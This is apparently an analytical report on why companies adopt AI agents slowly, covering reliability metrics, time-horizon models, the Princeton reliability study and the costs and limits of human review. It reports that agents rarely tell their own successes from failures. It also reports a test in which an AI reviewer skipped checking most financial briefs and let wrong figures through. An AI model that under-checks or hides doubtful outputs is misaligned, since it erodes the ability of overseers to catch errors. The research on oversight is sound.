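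Some survey answers also change faster than the underlying problems could. The share of American leaders surveyed by KPMG who called data quality a barrier to their AI strategy rose from 37 percent at the start of 2025 to 82 percent in the third quarter, then fell to 65 percent in the fourth. The share citing workforce resistance as a challenge in deploying agents fell from 47 to 21 percent in a single quarter. These swings more likely reflect differences in who answered or what news they had recently read.

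Asking companies what they have done may be more informative than asking what worries them. Budget ranked near the bottom of the concerns in KPMG's 2025 US survey, yet in its global survey in spring 2026, nearly half of organisations had delayed or scaled back agents when costs began to outweigh benefits. The samples and dates differ, but the findings are compatible, since a company can have money for agents and still refuse to spend it on one that loses money.

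Organizations that run surveys choose which answers to offer, and some, like KPMG, sell solutions to the problems they report. One section of KPMG's global report is titled "The problem isn't AI. It's the enterprise." The eleven challenges KPMG published included data, returns, employee adoption and leadership, but not agents making mistakes. The closest was "personal trust in AI", which 23 percent of executives ranked in their top three. KPMG may be right about the enterprise, but its list can't rule out agent errors as the problem because it doesn't include them. Cleanlab, which sells reliability tools, concluded that reliability was the weakest part of its respondents' systems.

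### Whether stated obstacles predict adoption

If firms know what is holding them back, those that name more obstacles should adopt less AI. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with firms' answers to Eurostat surveys from 2021 to 2025, covering 24 industries in 15 EU countries. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and between industries, so that high adoption in Denmark or the software industry couldn't produce the result alone.

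The obstacles firms reported were associated with modestly lower AI adoption. Where the combined measure of obstacles was one standard deviation higher, the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI was about 0.14 standard deviations lower. When Cette and colleagues analyzed each obstacle alone, it was associated with lower adoption, but when they analyzed all the obstacles together, none had a detectable effect. The obstacles tend to occur in the same places. An industry short of experts, for example, is usually short of usable data as well, so they couldn't tell which shortage matters.

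Cette and colleagues sorted the reasons firms gave into three groups: cost; legal, privacy and ethical concerns; and "mismatch", which covers lack of expertise, poor data, incompatible equipment and lack of usefulness. On average from 2021 to 2024, the first two groups were associated with lower adoption, while mismatch wasn't. In 2025, only mismatch was. They conclude that the binding constraint has shifted towards having the right expertise, data and systems.

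That claim is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The mismatch group includes both firms that want AI but can't find anyone to install it and firms that looked at it and found no use for it. Hiring an expert would help only the firms that want AI. Cette and colleagues also acknowledge that causation could run the other way, since using more AI may make firms notice that they lack skills. Some negative link between obstacles and adoption would appear even if the obstacles had deterred no firms, because only firms that don't use AI can name an obstacle. A firm that adopts AI therefore moves from the obstacle count to the adopter count.

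Firms' earlier investments are more persuasive evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's explanation. Industries that had more computing specialists and training before the survey period later used AI more widely, as did those that had invested more in management and organisation. Industries one standard deviation higher on either measure had about a fifth of a standard deviation more firms using at least three kinds of AI. Later AI use can't have caused the earlier training, although well-run industries may do more of both. This supports the executives who say that skills matter, at least for AI in general. But we can't tell from this whether skills matter more than reliability, because neither Eurostat's reasons nor the other factors in the analysis included how often AI gets things wrong.

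## How reliable agents are on repeated and long tasks

AI agents have become much more accurate since 2024, but they have improved far less at getting the same result twice and at recognising their own mistakes. An average success rate doesn't show either weakness. It also doesn't show that the best agents tend to fail on the same tasks each time, which is more encouraging for companies.

### Repeated tasks

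Suppose eight customers send the shop's refund agent the same kind of request in one day, and the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on average. The probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task is called pass^k. If the agent has a 90 percent chance on every kind of request, pass^8 is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

so more often than not, at least one of the eight customers gets a wrong answer. Now suppose the agent always succeeds on half the kinds of request and succeeds 80 percent of the time on the other half. The average is still 90 percent, but pass^8 is higher:

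½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.58

If the agent always gets nine kinds of request right and always gets the tenth wrong, its pass^8 is 90 percent. If the errors are instead spread evenly over all the tasks, the same average success rate gives a pass^8 of 43 percent.

Another measure, pass@k, gives higher scores because it is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works. It is a poor guide to how well an agent would handle the shop's refunds, because the shop can't issue a refund several times and keep only the best attempt.

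### Long tasks

Errors also add up within a task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a task of 100 independent steps only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it 90 percent of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9 percent of the time.

That calculation is too pessimistic if the agent corrects its own errors. An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps, but catches and fixes nine errors in ten, completes the same task about 90 percent of the time. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference between models in a simulated shop for computer parts. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't stock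 the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched another way.

Most real work doesn't divide neatly into steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord used time to measure task length instead. His model, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), builds on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then estimates each agent's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than humans.

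Ord assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task if it hasn't failed already. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element. For a task that takes a human time t, and an agent with a 50 percent horizon of T₅₀,

success = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Solving for 99 percent success gives t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/0.99), or about 1.45 percent of T₅₀. An agent with a ten-hour horizon can therefore reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of up to about nine minutes, and 99.9 percent only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. If this is right, an agent reported to do ten-hour tasks may still be too unreliable for a company to leave unsupervised on a ten-minute task.

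### Checking the half-life model

Under Ord's model, an agent's 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it was a quarter to a sixth. The gap persists in newer AI models, based on horizons that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

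| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |

The first two gaps are within the margins of error, but all three are in the same direction. Opus 4.6 more than doubled the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.5, while its 80 percent horizon grew by less than half. A company that needs the work done right 80 percent of the time therefore gained much less from the upgrade than the growth in the 50 percent horizon suggests.

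Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k, for how the risk changes during a task:

success = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

A k of 1 means that the risk of failure stays constant, as in the old model, and a k below 1 means that it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. With that value, an agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at 80 percent of tasks that take about 90 minutes, but reaches 99 percent only on tasks that take about 30 seconds. It does better on very long tasks than the old model predicts, succeeding at 35 percent of twenty-hour tasks instead of 25 percent.

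The half-minute figure depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. Hamilton's curve fits about as well as the one METR uses, but Ord notes that it gives a 99 percent horizon only one-twentieth as long. He concludes that horizons at 99 percent are "deeply uncertain". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

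The risk may also only appear to fall during a task. Suppose half of all tasks, at every length, are low-risk, with a half-life of 100 hours, and the other half are high-risk, with a half-life of one hour. The risk is constant within each task, but an agent facing this mixture has a 50 percent horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 43 minutes, close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Success falls quickly at first because the high-risk tasks fail, then levels off because nearly all the remaining successes are on low-risk tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such mixtures could produce a family of horizon curves, including any of METR's curves whose 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

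In this invented example, when all kinds of tasks are mixed together, the agent is 99 percent reliable only on those that take a person less than two minutes. If a company could pick out the tame tasks, it could give the agent ones that take a person nearly an hour and a half, at the same reliability.

When agents repeat tasks, their failures seem to concentrate on particular ones. METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the length at which it succeeds about half the time on average. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an estimate that 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. He also cites a finding that the horizon for four successes in a row is about 2.3 times shorter than for one success.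 Under Ord's original model it would be four times shorter, because doing a one-hour task four times would be as risky as doing one four-hour task.

Zhao's own experiments suggest another problem with the simple arithmetic, since a step can get harder when it is part of a longer task. He gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of 24 or 48 calculations in which the first 24 were identical. In 800 runs at each length, it got the first 24 all right in 697 of the short runs and 573 of the long ones. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse still when he doubled its chain from 48 to 96. Much of the loss seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Larger models may lose less accuracy, but a shop that tests its agent on single-item returns shouldn't assume the same accuracy per item when a customer returns thirty.

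Time horizon estimates are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR had few tasks left that were difficult for the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would barely change the rate of growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

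### The Princeton study

The most detailed measurements of reliability come from a Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues that appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

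Each agent attempted every task five times. To test consistency, the team compared the outcomes, actions and resource use across the five runs. To test robustness, they paraphrased each instruction five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time and changed details such as date formats. To test predictability, they waited until the agent had finished and then asked how confident it was. To test safety, they had another language model search the transcripts for broken rules and rate the harm.

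Their formula for the consistency of outcomes on one task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that correctly approves a refund on three runs out of five has p = 0.6 and scores only 0.04. Four out of five scores 0.36. Five out of five scores 1, but so does zero out of five, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeded at just 17 percent of tasks and still scored 0.80 for consistency, nearly as high as the best agents.

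The original formula was harsher, giving a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted for no more than three. After readers pointed out the mistake, the team corrected it. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers in several ways, including from websites that hosted them, and that missing software had made agents fail every task involving an Excel file. The table averages the corrected scores for the five least accurate and five most accurate agents.

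| Measure (1 is best) | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Similar resource use on repeated runs | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Coping with tool failures | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Coping with paraphrased instructions | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Calibration (stated confidence matches success rate) | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Telling successes from failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
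| Following rules | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The more accurate agents are much better calibrated and break far fewer rules, but they are only slightly better at telling which of their answers are wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of requests and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which requests a clerk should check. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80 percent accuracy, scored 0.54 for telling successes from failures, barely better than guessing.

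Overall reliability rose slowly. It improved moderately on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

The trend is flat partly because of how the team built its overall score. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and most agents already handled tool failures and changed formats almost perfectly, so that part had little room to rise. The team also designed its measures so that better accuracy wouldn't automatically improve them. This makes sense for studying reliability separately, but a company benefits from accuracy too.

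A company that gives an agent the same job every day cares about pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds on all k attempts, which has risen a great deal. The tracker's accuracy and consistency scores, adjusted for there being only five runs, imply that the average chance of two successes in a row is about 24 percent for the five least accurate agents and 71 percent for the five most accurate.

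The same figures show that the most accurate agent fails mostly on the same tasks from run to run, as agents do in METR's data. Its consistency score implies that two runs of the same task disagree only about 9 percent of the time. They would disagree 32 percent of the time if the agent had an 80 percent chance of success on every task. It is therefore closer to the shop agent that fails on gift cards than to the one that can fail on anything.

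If an agent's failures are concentrated in certain kinds of request, that helps a shop only if it can find out which kinds they are. The agent's confidence won't reveal them, so someone has to test it on many kinds of request and look for a pattern. This should work for refunds, where a few types of request make up most of the volume, but it will work less well for an assistant that gets a new kind of task every hour.

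### From test scores to adoption

The Princeton results can't show that unreliability slows adoption, because the study contains no data on companies. It covers two benchmarks, and with only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. For each benchmark, the team used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. A company might build a much better one, with checks on every payment, or a much worse one. The team plans to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents that many programmers use.

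Some features of the tests probably made agents look more consistent than they are. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where they could, but companies may leave it on to get better answers. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to trick the agent.

Timing also weakens the reliability explanation. McKinsey's figure for the share of large companies scaling agents rose thirteen points in a year when reliability hardly changed by Princeton's overall score. Either agents had become accurate enough for the jobs these companies had in mind, or the companies found ways to use unreliable agents safely. Low reliability may still have kept them from giving agents other jobs, or more autonomy in the same ones.

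The study's advice to companies is sound even if its explanation of slow adoption is wrong. In Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the researchers told the US standards agency that a single run shouldn't count as proof that an agent can do a task reliably. A manager who watches one successful demonstration learns little about how the agent will handle the next hundred requests.

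### Newer models and office work

Stronger models released since Princeton's tests still fall short on realistic office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

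Poor work is a somewhat different problem from inconsistency. An agent that writes the same mediocre report every time is already consistent, so making it more consistent wouldn't help. If a company's pilots fail because the work isn't good enough, the obstacle is the agent's capability, although the manager may well call it unreliability.

METR found a similar weakness in November 2026, when it published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving fast but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR's older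 tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR warns that most jobs are messier.

The customer-service tests by Ritchie and colleagues are closer to the refund agent's work. GPT-5.2, the best model when the tests were run in December 2025, failed about 40 percent of 150 tasks. Weaker models often put information in the wrong field or skipped a necessary search. Stronger models usually gathered the right facts but failed to draw the right conclusion from them. For example, GPT-5 was asked to find support tickets that belonged under "returns" and missed one from a parent who wanted a refund because a child had used the parent's card without permission. The ticket said the package had just arrived, so a clerk would have seen that the parent had something to send back.

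Errors like this are hard to guard against because the agent calls the right tools and produces a plausible answer. An automatic check for failed searches or missing fields would miss them. However, the agents in the simulation had no human colleague to consult, and a company could send any message mentioning a stolen card straight to a clerk.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Rabanser and colleagues want 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work, which would be a strict standard for the refund agent. With 1,000 requests a week, the agent would make ten mistakes a week at 99 percent accuracy, one a week at 99.9 percent, and one about every two years at 99.999 percent.

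Most shops don't need that. Suppose the agent saves $2.50 per request and a typical mistake costs $40. The shop comes out ahead as long as the error rate is below

$2.50 ÷ $40 = 6.25 percent

so accuracy of about 94 percent is enough. If a mistake costs $25,000, the same formula requires 99.99 percent, well within the researchers' range. The required level thus depends far more on the cost of a mistake than on anything about the agent.

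People make mistakes too. If the shop's clerks already get 2 percent of refunds wrong, and their mistakes cost the same, the agent can get 8.25 percent wrong before the shop is worse off. Skilled humans also fail some of METR's tasks, and METR bases its time estimates on their successful attempts. According to Ord, if a human and an agent had the same 50 percent horizon, the agent would do better on very short tasks. But METR's human testers were contractors new to the work, so an experienced clerk might do much better than they did.

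The comparison with people has limits. Ten clerks who misread the returns policy will probably misread it in different ways, and one may ask a colleague, whereas a single agent can make the same mistake on every request until somebody notices. The break-even formula also relies on averages, which is reasonable for $40 refunds but not for an agent that could delete the customer database, because one such mistake could cost more than years of savings.

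Safety engineers treat severe failures separately from minor ones. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours but tolerates many small faults. An accuracy target of 99.999 percent is a poor equivalent because a misspelled name and a ruinous payment count equally toward it. A company could accept an agent that is wrong 3 percent of the time if it had good reason to believe that none of those errors could be serious.

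When a company needs very high reliability, proving that an agent has it can take longer than achieving it. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. If an agent succeeded on all 130 of Princeton's airline runs, we could conclude only that its error rate was probably below 2.3 percent, and even that limit is too low because the runs repeat the same 26 tasks and so aren't fully independent. Showing 99.9 percent accuracy takes about 3,000 requests without an error, or three weeks of the shop's business with someone checking every answer. Showing 99.999 percent takes 300,000, or nearly six years. The supplier would replace the model many times in that period, and the shop would have to restart the test each time.

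## What human review costs and when it cancels the saving

A company can use an agent that makes mistakes if people check its work, but this saves money only when reviewers catch most of the errors and checking costs much less than doing the task.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose a person does a task for h dollars, while one run of an agent costs a. The agent succeeds with probability p, and an error that nobody catches costs the company L. Without review, the expected cost of using the agent is

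a + (1 − p)L

Now suppose a reviewer checks every result at a cost of r and misses a share m of the errors. Whenever the reviewer catches an error, a person redoes the task from scratch. The expected cost is then

a + r + (1 − p)(1 − m)h + (1 − p)mL

The third term is the cost of redoing the task, and the last is the cost of errors that review misses. The agent is worth using if the total is below h, assuming for now that the person never makes a mistake.

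For example, if h = $50, a = $2, r = $10, p = 0.9 and m = 0.1, the agent without review is cheaper than the person only if an uncaught error costs less than $480. Adding a reviewer raises that limit about sevenfold, to $3,350, which is nearly as much as making the agent ten times less error-prone would.

Review can cancel most of the saving on cheap tasks. In the failed refund pilot, it cost $3 for a clerk to handle a request, 50 cents for the agent to do it and $2 to check the agent's work. The table gives the limits for both tasks if reviewers miss a tenth of the errors, excluding the supplier's fixed fee.

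| Task | Agent's success rate | Highest affordable L without review | Highest affordable L with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 task, $10 review | 90% | $480 | $3,350 |
| $50 task, $10 review | 99% | $4,800 | $37,550 |
| $3 refund, $2 review | 90% | $25 | $23 |
| $3 refund, $2 review | 99% | $250 | $473 |

If a wrong refund costs $40, the 90 percent agent loses money with or without review. Checking every refund lowers the limit slightly because review costs nearly as much as the work. A more reliable agent or a cheaper check would fix this. A company with the $50 task and $1,000 errors needs neither, since it can already profit from the 90 percent agent by hiring a reviewer. The cost of an error and the cost of checking therefore matter as much as the error rate.

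A better agent also saves little if the company keeps checking everything. With $1,000 errors, the 90 percent agent costs $102 per task without review and $26.50 with it. For the 99 percent agent, review slightly raises the cost, from $12 to $13.45, of which $10 goes to the reviewer.

If a person doing the $50 task gets 2 percent of results wrong, the agent that is 90 percent accurate is cheaper even with human review, no matter how much an error costs, because only about 1.2 percent of its results are still wrong after review. But this assumes that reviewers catch nine in ten errors, which is optimistic.

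### Review and rework in office tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, estimated how much time AI models save once an expert has reviewed their work. It tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and sales forecasts. On a set of 220 tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, which cost $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's version, which cost $86. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the expert. But once the expert had reviewed its version and redone every task where the human version was at least as good, the process was only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. It was 1.39 times faster if the expert kept asking GPT-5 for new versions until one was good enough. With GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, reviewing one version of each task and redoing the work where needed took longer than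 working without AI.

That calculation is unfavorable to GPT-5. Other experts rated only about 29 percent of GPT-5's losing versions bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, at most 18 percent of all tasks, the work would go a little more than twice as fast. The review time may also be overestimated, since it came from graders who were comparing two or more pieces of work. But Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that reviewers catch every mistake, and they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures.

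Newer models win more often, but their work still takes time to review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing a 404-minute task, even an instant and perfect model can't make the process more than about 3.7 times faster. For a larger speedup, the company has to review faster or review less.

Lijo also calculates a break-even point for errors from an earlier experiment, in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 minutes for those without AI, but 60 percent got the right answer, compared with 84.5 percent. The time saved was worth the extra errors only if a company could catch and undo a wrong answer using less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time, and few wrong answers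 in consulting can be fixed that quickly.

There is less evidence on how much rework is left after the first user's own checks. The 16 experienced programmers in METR's early-2025 study spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their code after a colleague's review when they could use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the difference could easily be due to chance.

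### When reviewers can't keep up

A company has a limited number of people who know the work well enough to check it, and agents can fill their time quickly. The break-even formula leaves out this limit because it treats r as a fixed price at which the company can always buy another review. Programming is the clearest example, because programmers usually submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect.

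Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked, 56 percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22 percent said it had become easier. Sixty percent saw oversized changes more often, and 47 percent more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted. One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These are recollections from one company, and fewer than a tenth of the developers invited took part, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of change.

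Reviewers now do some of the work that code authors used to do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. About half of those asked said that code authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, so the reviewer has to work out what it was for. The paper calls this "reviewability debt". Respondents were willing to review AI-written code if it came with a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That is a modest increase per change, so the number and size of changes probably add more to the burden than their quality.

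Agents may save time for the person producing the work but take up a senior colleague's time with review. A manager who measures only how fast people produce work will see a success, even though finished work may not reach customers any faster. Review limits how widely a company can use agents more than whether it can start using them. One team can review a few agent-written changes a day, but when every team uses agents, they compete for the same reviewers.

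### How many errors reviewers miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the visible tests didn't catch. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, or 61 percent. In 79 percent of those failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

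In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but often it was the wrong kind. In one task, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants ran a check that could expose the defect in about half the cases, and in five of those they saw the evidence without recognising the problem.

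If reviewers miss 60 percent of errors, the highest error cost the company can afford on the $50 task falls from $3,350 to $600. The limit with no review is $480, so the company would be paying $10 a task for review that raises the limit by only $120.

A company's own reviewers might do better. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects, compared with 17 percent for the beginners. Across all participants, the share fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions did. But reviewers at work may be less suspicious, because most of the output they see is fine. The agent in the experiment produced faulty code in two tasks out of three. Participants fixed half the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between. The one-in-eleven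 figure rests on six people, but it is what we'd expect if a run of good work makes people check less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks.

Reviewers also miss errors in work done by people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 scientific peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Companies have always relied on imperfect review, but human authors also bring their own care and understanding to the work, which may be missing when an agent does it.

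Lijo's mathematical model connects the time spent on review to the errors missed. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of still not having found an error after V minutes is

m = e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, a ten-minute review misses 14 percent of errors and a six-minute review misses 30 percent. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week for review and gets 600 changes, a tenth of them faulty. Each change gets ten minutes, and about eight faulty ones slip through. If agents raise the number of changes to 1,000 with the same error rate, each gets six minutes and about 30 slip through. Output rises by two thirds while uncaught errors nearly quadruple.

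Lijo uses the model to show that when a reviewer balances checking time against the cost of errors, the share of finished work that is bad stays the same however good the agent is, until the agent is good enough not to check. Until then, a better agent speeds up the process without reducing the final error rate, because the reviewer checks less. Each tenfold cut in the agent's error rate removes the same amount of checking, about 11.5 minutes if κ is five. This result depends on the exact shape of the search curve, and Lijo found that it fails for other plausible shapes.

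A safer prediction is that people who overrate an agent will work faster and let more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs for wrong figures. In one part of the test, 30 percent of the briefs had an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When they gave a rate of 3 percent, the reviewer didn't check 29 of 40 briefs at all, and 22.5 percent of all the briefs went out with wrong figures. A company could let errors through in the same way if it bases its review policy on a benchmark score that is higher than the agent's accuracy on the company's own work. Lijo notes, however, that the test isn't direct evidence about people.

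No one has run an equally clean experiment on human reviewers with a growing workload. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that workload is among the strongest influences on the quality of code review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains how repeated approval requests can lead reviewers to approve automatically, and how this can go unnoticed for a long time before a visible failure. The explanation is plausible and agrees with what developers told Newman and colleagues, but it isn't backed by measurements.

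### Verification as the scarce input

Some economists expect checking to become the main limit on what AI can contribute. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost of verification = wage × delay before the outcome is known ÷ reviewer's experience

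Reviewers check faster with experience, but experts are scarce and their wages may rise faster than their speed. In this model, an agent's work counts as productive only where it is cheaper than a person's and the company can afford to verify it. Catalini and colleagues argue that this explains why AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds.

They also expect the shortage to get worse. Junior staff become good reviewers by doing routine work, so a company that gives that work to agents trains fewer future reviewers. The survey by Newman and colleagues found early signs of this, with 62 percent of respondents saying that reviewing a colleague's code felt less like mentoring than before.

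When verification is too expensive, a company can either hold the agent back or use it unchecked, so the theory doesn't straightforwardly predict slow adoption. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use the agent unchecked if somebody else bears the losses from its errors. In the break-even formula, L is the company's own loss. A shop that wrongly refuses refunds may lose little if most customers give up, so it can profitably run an agent that a more accountable shop would reject. Costly verification should therefore slow adoption most in areas such as medicine and finance, where courts and regulators hold companies responsible for mistakes.

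Catalini and colleagues offer a model but no measurements, and its treatment of delay is questionable. It multiplies an expert's wage by the whole time before the outcome is known, because the expert is considered responsible throughout. By that calculation, a ten-minute check of a five-year business plan costs five years of wages, even though a company might learn a good deal in those ten minutes. Their broader point still holds, because some errors don't show up in any inspection a company can afford.

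### Ways to review less

Companies can cut the cost of review by checking a sample of an agent's work, sending only doubtful cases to people, or having software do the checking. Each method depends on conditions that a company has to test for itself.

A company that chooses tasks to review at random spends the least by reviewing either all of them or none, depending on whether a review saves more than it costs on average. With the 90 percent agent and $1,000 errors, reviewing half the tasks costs about $64 per task on average, compared with $26.50 for reviewing them all. Sampling is still useful for detecting changes in the error rate. If the 99 percent agent's error rate jumped to 10 percent, a weekly sample of 50 tasks would very probably reveal it, even if reviewers missed a tenth of the errors. Reviews can also show when an agent's error rate is low enough to stop reviewing its work.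 In the $50 example with $1,000 errors, review costs more than it saves once the error rate is below about 1.2 percent. Establishing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 255 error-free reviews in a row.

Sending only doubtful cases to people, often called escalation, can save much more if those cases can be identified. The shop whose agent fails only on gift-card orders can review a tenth of its requests and catch nearly every failure. When the only signal is the agent's stated confidence, the gain may be small. *READY or Not* tested this on 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.8 and 72.5 percent correctly on their own. To meet a target of 76 percent with statistical confidence, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. At $10 a review, the difference is $960 per thousand cases. Both models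 needed a lot of review to reach a target less than four percentage points above their own accuracy, and the calculation relies on an assumption about how often reviewers would get the escalated cases right.

The size and type of a task can also help predict how much review it will need. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 code changes written by agents, 28.3 percent of which programmers merged immediately. Before anyone had read the code, a simple model based on file types and the size of the change ranked 69 percent of the most laborious changes in the top fifth of its list. This helps a team plan its time, but it doesn't show which changes are most dangerous. A one-line change to a payment rule, for example, is quick to review but could be very expensive if it's wrong.

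Better displays may save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In the formula, r fell and m stayed about the same.

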